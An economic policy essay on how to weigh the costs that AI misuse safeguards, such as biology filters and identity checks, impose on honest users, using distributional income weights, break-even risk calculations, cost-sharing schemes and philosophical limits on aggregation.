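OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) still requires US agencies to make a reasoned finding that a regulation's benefits justify its costs before issuing it, unless the law prevents this. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes a November article by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the required analysis is of little use for rules on taxes and government benefits because it ignores their distributional goals.

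Britain has kept distributional weights in its guidance on policy appraisal. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026*, the government's manual for appraising policies, suggests showing how a proposal affects different parts of society. It also requires any summary of local effects to appear beside the national figure. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's stronger encouragement to use weights where they are relevant, but London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds no major new guidance on distributional analysis.

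The 2022 edition of the Green Book used an e of 1.3, close to the American 1.4, although HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* accepts that a range of values is plausible. Private companies don't have to follow any of this guidance, so a developer can choose a classifier's threshold without doing this kind of analysis.

### Two safeguards with the same total

Suppose two safeguards each cost honest people $100 million and prevent $150 million of harm. Safeguard A, which might be a short puzzle, takes $1 worth of time from each of 100 million people with average incomes. Safeguard B, which might be a badly run fraud check, takes $10,000 from each of 10,000 people with half the average income. For now, assume that the victims of the misuse have average incomes.

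| $ million | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 150 | 150 |
| Cost, every dollar equal | 100 | 100 |
| Net benefit, every dollar equal | 50 | 50 |
| Cost, weighted with e = 1.4 | 100 | 264 |
| Net benefit, weighted | 50 | −114 |

The standard test does not distinguish between the two, but B clearly fails when weights are applied. B fails at any value of e above about 0.6, so the exact value hardly matters here.

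Even $264 million is probably too low. A weight of 2.64 is right for the first dollar that someone on half the average income loses, but each further dollar hurts more, because the person has less left. If Y is the average income, y the person's own income and L the loss, then with an e of 1.4

weighted loss = Y × [(Y ÷ (y − L))^0.4 − (Y ÷ y)^0.4] ÷ 0.4

If the average income is $60,000, a $10,000 loss to a person on $30,000 does as much harm as $34,900 of small losses spread across average earners. Safeguard B then costs $349 million, not $264 million. A $20,000 loss would count as $109,000, so doubling the loss roughly triples the harm. This assumes the whole loss comes out of one year's spending. People who have savings, or who can spread the loss over several years, suffer less, so the simple weight is more accurate for them.

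The victims of misuse need weights too. The next table changes only their income and uses the simple weights.

| Victims' income | Harm prevented, weighted | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | $396 million | $296 million | $132 million |
| Average | $150 million | $50 million | −$114 million |
| Twice the average | $57 million | −$43 million | −$207 million |

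B passes again if the victims are as poor as the people it burdens, but even A fails if they are rich. An analyst who weights only the honest users' losses will therefore reject too many safeguards that protect poor people from scams. Each victim's loss can also be large. If the $150 million belonged to 5,000 people on average incomes who would each have lost $30,000, the formula for large losses would value preventing their losses at about $240 million, which is still less than B's $349 million cost.

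### What income weights miss

Income weights make the burden of some AI safeguards look smaller than it does in the standard test. Suppose a biology filter costs 10,000 biologists $1,000 each, or $10 million in total, and these biologists earn twice the average income. With an e of 1.4, the weighted cost is only $3.8 million. But the reason to worry about these biologists is that the burden is concentrated on them and recurs every working day, not that they are poor.

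A table of costs by group would show this better than a single weighted total. Circular A-4 suggested breaking effects down by categories such as disability, occupation and geography as well as income, and warned that broad groups can hide a burden. If a safeguard harms only the poorest tenth of users, the average harm across the poorest quarter is only 40% of the average harm to that tenth. A developer could publish separate false-positive rates for biologists, security workers and users without a passport long before it had data on users' incomes.

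The analyst also has to work out who bears each cost. The circular warns, for example, that a licence meant to improve safety can keep out new firms and let established ones charge more. Vetted access for security work might have the same effect.

When a company charges for a request that its filter wrongly blocks, the charge is a transfer. The user's loss equals the company's gain, so the two cancel out in the standard test. If dollars are weighted by income, a dollar lost by a student on half the average income counts as $2.64, while a dollar gained by a shareholder on five times the average counts as 11 cents. The charge then counts as a net loss unless it brings some benefit, such as deterring attacks.

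AI services have users all over the world, which makes the weights much larger. A person with a tenth of the average American income would get a weight of about 25. A national government would normally count mainly its own residents, but a global company has no obvious reason to limit its count to one country.

### When the harm is a catastrophe

Weights matter less when a safeguard might prevent a disaster. Suppose a safeguard costs honest users $1 billion and is meant to prevent a loss of $1 trillion. It breaks even when

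cut in probability = weighted cost ÷ size of the loss

If every dollar counts equally, the safeguard has to cut the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If the honest users who pay all have half the average income, the cost counts as $2.64 billion and the cut has to be 0.26 percentage points.

Most of the loss in a pandemic would be deaths. Some US agencies value each death prevented at about $12 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to roughly 83,000 deaths. Circular A-4 recommended valuing the lives of rich and poor people equally, so an analyst following it would weight the money that honest users lose by income, but not the lives saved.

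If the safeguard would plausibly cut the risk by a percentage point, its expected benefit is $10 billion. Weights could then make its cost exceed its benefit only if they multiplied the cost by more than ten, which would require the people who bear it to earn less than a fifth of the average. That is very unlikely for a filter that mainly blocks professional biologists in rich countries.

When two designs protect the public equally well, a developer can choose whom to burden, and weights can still change which design is better. Suppose each design cuts the risk by one point, but the first costs average earners $1 billion and the second costs people on half the average income $800 million. Under the standard test, the second is better by $200 million. With weights, the second design's cost rises to $2.1 billion, so the first is better by $1.1 billion.

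### When nobody knows the probability

The weak point of this calculation is the cut in probability, which nobody can measure. Suppose experts can say only that it lies between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, and think it as likely to be below 0.1 as above it. If the likelihood is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale on each side of 0.1, the safeguard has a 50% chance of being worth at least $1 billion, but only a 29% chance of being worth at least the weighted figure of $2.64 billion.

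The average cut is about 0.21 points, for an expected benefit of $2.1 billion. The safeguard passes the standard test but fails the weighted one, so the weights change the answer here. But the experts' guess about the best case matters more than the choice of weights, because if they raise the top of their range from 1 point to 3, the average rises to about 0.52 points and the safeguard passes both tests.

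This sensitivity makes the method easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Analysts can guard against this by publishing the break-even figure and asking people who know the threat whether the safeguard could plausibly achieve it. They can also compare safeguards by how much each burdens honest users for the same reduction in risk, since exaggerating the disaster then inflates the estimated benefit of each safeguard equally.

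Uncertainty is also a good reason to start with strict safeguards that a developer can loosen later, as Anthropic did with its biology filter, because nobody can undo a pandemic. But this holds only if the developer collects evidence in the meantime and has a date for reviewing the rule.

If some would-be attackers move to another model and succeed there, this displacement means the safeguard has to stop even more attackers on its own service to reduce the world's total risk by the same amount. The table shows how much the $1 billion safeguard would have to reduce the risk from its own service.

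| Share of the blocked risk that moves elsewhere | Break-even cut, every dollar equal | Break-even cut, payers on half the average income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 points | 0.26 points |
| Half | 0.20 points | 0.53 points |
| Nine-tenths | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |

If the service created a risk of only 2%, a safeguard that needs a 2.6-point cut can't pass, however well it works. Honest users lose less if they can switch to a rival model, which makes a safeguard easier to justify. In both cases the result depends on what rival models can do, so a developer has to repeat the calculation whenever a strong open-weight model comes out.

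### What studies of AI risk count

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known economic study of this kind. It starts from the value that people place on their own lives and doesn't deal with separate groups. If a death counts as a $10 million loss, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

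Jones's argument makes it hard to dismiss expensive safeguards just because the disaster is unlikely. But he models a typical person who pays and benefits like everyone else. A government could come close to that by funding safeguards with a broad tax. A filter that blocks molecular design can't spread the burden that way, because the lost work falls on biologists while everyone shares the protection.

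Developers' safety frameworks mostly set limits on risk instead of comparing costs and benefits. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, focuses on severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before releasing it. The framework partly accounts for displacement, since OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. Neither it nor the frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published that year estimate how much safeguards burden different groups of honest users.

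A fixed limit helps when the developer has a commercial interest in the result, because the developer can't use an optimistic estimate to get around it. But the limit gives the developer no reason to prefer the least burdensome of several adequate safeguards.

Official impact assessments count financial costs more carefully, but mainly those borne by businesses. When the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it cited savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs across its digital rules by 2029. Britain's assessment of longer payment holds left out the cost of delaying legitimate payments.

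Researchers who propose safeguards tend to list the burdens without putting a monetary value on them. Wybitul names privacy, unequal access and extra friction from false positives as trade-offs of tying access to credentials. None of these studies and assessments breaks down an AI safeguard's burden on honest users by income, occupation or disability.

### Who could pay instead

The people whom a safeguard blocks don't have to bear its whole cost. Suppose that running a biology safeguard well, with expert reviewers and quick appeals, costs $50 million a year. If 100,000 biologists pay for it, each owes $500. If 100 million users share it, each owes 50 cents. (These numbers are invented.)

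Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* suggests charging biologists more by offering advanced biology through a separate service at a substantially higher price, such as five times the normal one. The higher price would discourage unnecessary use and pay for the monitoring. The proposal also mentions a fixed monthly fee for each user, because checking and monitoring a person may cost the developer money even if they make few requests.

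The surcharge, like Anthropic's charge for some blocked requests, would deter few people who are trying to build a weapon. If a request ordinarily costs ten cents, an attacker who needs 1,000 answers would pay only $400 more. A laboratory that sends 100,000 requests a year would pay $50,000 instead of $10,000. Large drug companies could afford this, but a university group might have to give up a piece of equipment or part of a salary.

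Anderljung and Hazell mention requiring a small subscription fee for social media accounts to hinder misuse that needs many accounts, such as AI-run influence campaigns. They also cite Twitter's decision to charge for access to its programming interface, which the company said was partly meant to cut off bots.

When safeguards are meant to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, spreading their cost over all users seems fairer than leaving it with biologists, who benefit no more than anyone else. Non-users benefit too, which is an argument for paying partly from taxes. Taxes can also take more from people who can afford more. But if the state pays for safeguards, developers have less reason to make them cheap or to avoid building dangerous abilities into a general product. A developer that pays for its own safeguards keeps those incentives, though it will probably recover some of the money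 through prices.

The state or the developer could also compensate the people who lose. In the earlier example, safeguard B prevented $150 million of harm and took $100 million from 10,000 people. If average earners repaid those people in full, the burden would no longer fall on the poor, and a net benefit of $50 million would remain. Compensation would therefore be worthwhile if administering it cost less than $5,000 per person.

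The United States already does something similar for vaccines, which protect everyone but seriously injure a few people. It taxes each vaccine dose 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against, and uses the money to pay people whom vaccines have harmed. A comparable levy of ten cents a month on each of 50 million AI subscriptions would raise $60 million a year.

A developer that paid everyone it blocked would also pay attackers and attract people who want to get blocked. Paying only after a successful appeal avoids most of this, but people who don't appeal get nothing. For small losses, it is simpler to give honest users something that is useless to fraudsters, such as a better fallback model or free help with verification.

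### The cheapest cost avoider

Sharing a cost fairly doesn't ensure that anyone tries to reduce it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the cost of preventing them. One way to do this is to put the cost on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not it was at fault. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the accidents.

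Whoever runs a safeguard can usually prevent its false positives at the lowest cost. Suppose 5,000 programmers each lose ten minutes a week rewording blocked requests. At $50 an hour, they lose about $2.2 million a year. If the developer could prevent most of these blocks by spending $500,000 to retrain its classifier, it should do so. But it may not bother as long as the programmers bear the loss. Automatically giving users a small credit for each confirmed error would give the developer a reason to act, much as liability for fraud gives banks a reason to improve their security.

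Users can sometimes prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else. A vetted security firm can protect its own passwords for far less than it would cost an AI company to detect that a thief is using the account, so it is reasonable to make the firm bear the cost of protecting them.

The best place to intervene against misuse may be outside the AI system. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrate more on prohibited chemicals and their ingredients than on information about how toxic they are. A supplier that checks a few risky orders may burden far fewer honest people than a filter that checks every chemist's questions. Supplier checks can't stop an attacker who already has the materials, so very severe threats may justify using both checks and filters.

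Calabresi also recognised that the cheapest avoider may be a bad choice to carry a large loss, because the same sum hurts less when many people share it. A lone software maintainer might prevent an attack cheaply but would be ruined by a bill for the damage. Even a developer worth $500 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion pandemic, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. That is an argument for setting some safety requirements in advance, or for compulsory insurance.

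### Exclusions that people may refuse to trade

Many people would object to this approach in some cases, saying that a public agency shouldn't shut out blind people even if the puzzle saves everyone else more than blind people lose. Weights don't answer this objection, because they only change how much everyone else must save before the exclusion becomes acceptable.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a well-known argument against letting many people's small losses outweigh severe harm to one person. An accident at a television station leaves a technician in severe pain, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many viewers there are, because each viewer would lose only a little, and adding up their losses doesn't give any of them a claim as strong as the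 technician's.

By the same reasoning, a website can't justify excluding a deaf-blind visitor by adding up the seconds a puzzle saves other people. An agency couldn't defend stopping a family's only income without warning just because the average taxpayer saves a few dollars. Such protection might also extend to people excluded solely because of their nationality, or permanently banned with no explanation or appeal.

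One reply is that the victims of misuse have strong claims too. On Scanlon's argument, many trivial losses can't outweigh one person's serious loss, but a pandemic would kill people, and each of them would lose much more than a biologist who can't use the best model. The objection is therefore much stronger against safeguards that prevent only small losses of time or money than against a filter for biological weapons.

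It isn't decisive even for the weapons filter, because the filter reduces a risk rather than rescuing anyone in particular. Cutting the chance of death by one in a million for each of 300 million people gives each person a very small benefit, but it also saves 300 lives on average. Philosophers disagree about which description should count.

Rights also rarely apply regardless of the burden they impose. American disability law, for example, requires employers to make reasonable adjustments unless these would cause undue hardship. The case for a right to use a particular chatbot is also weaker than the case for a right to unemployment benefits or to take part in a public consultation, at least while other models can do the same work.

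An analyst can respect such limits by first ruling out designs that nobody should accept, such as one that gives people without standard documents no way to prove who they are, and then comparing the costs and benefits of the rest. The analyst can also estimate what a limit costs. If an identity check wrongly shuts out 20,000 people a year and a trained member of staff can resolve each case for $50, helping all of them costs $1 million. That adds 0.1 per cent to the cost of a safeguard that already costs honest users $1 billion.
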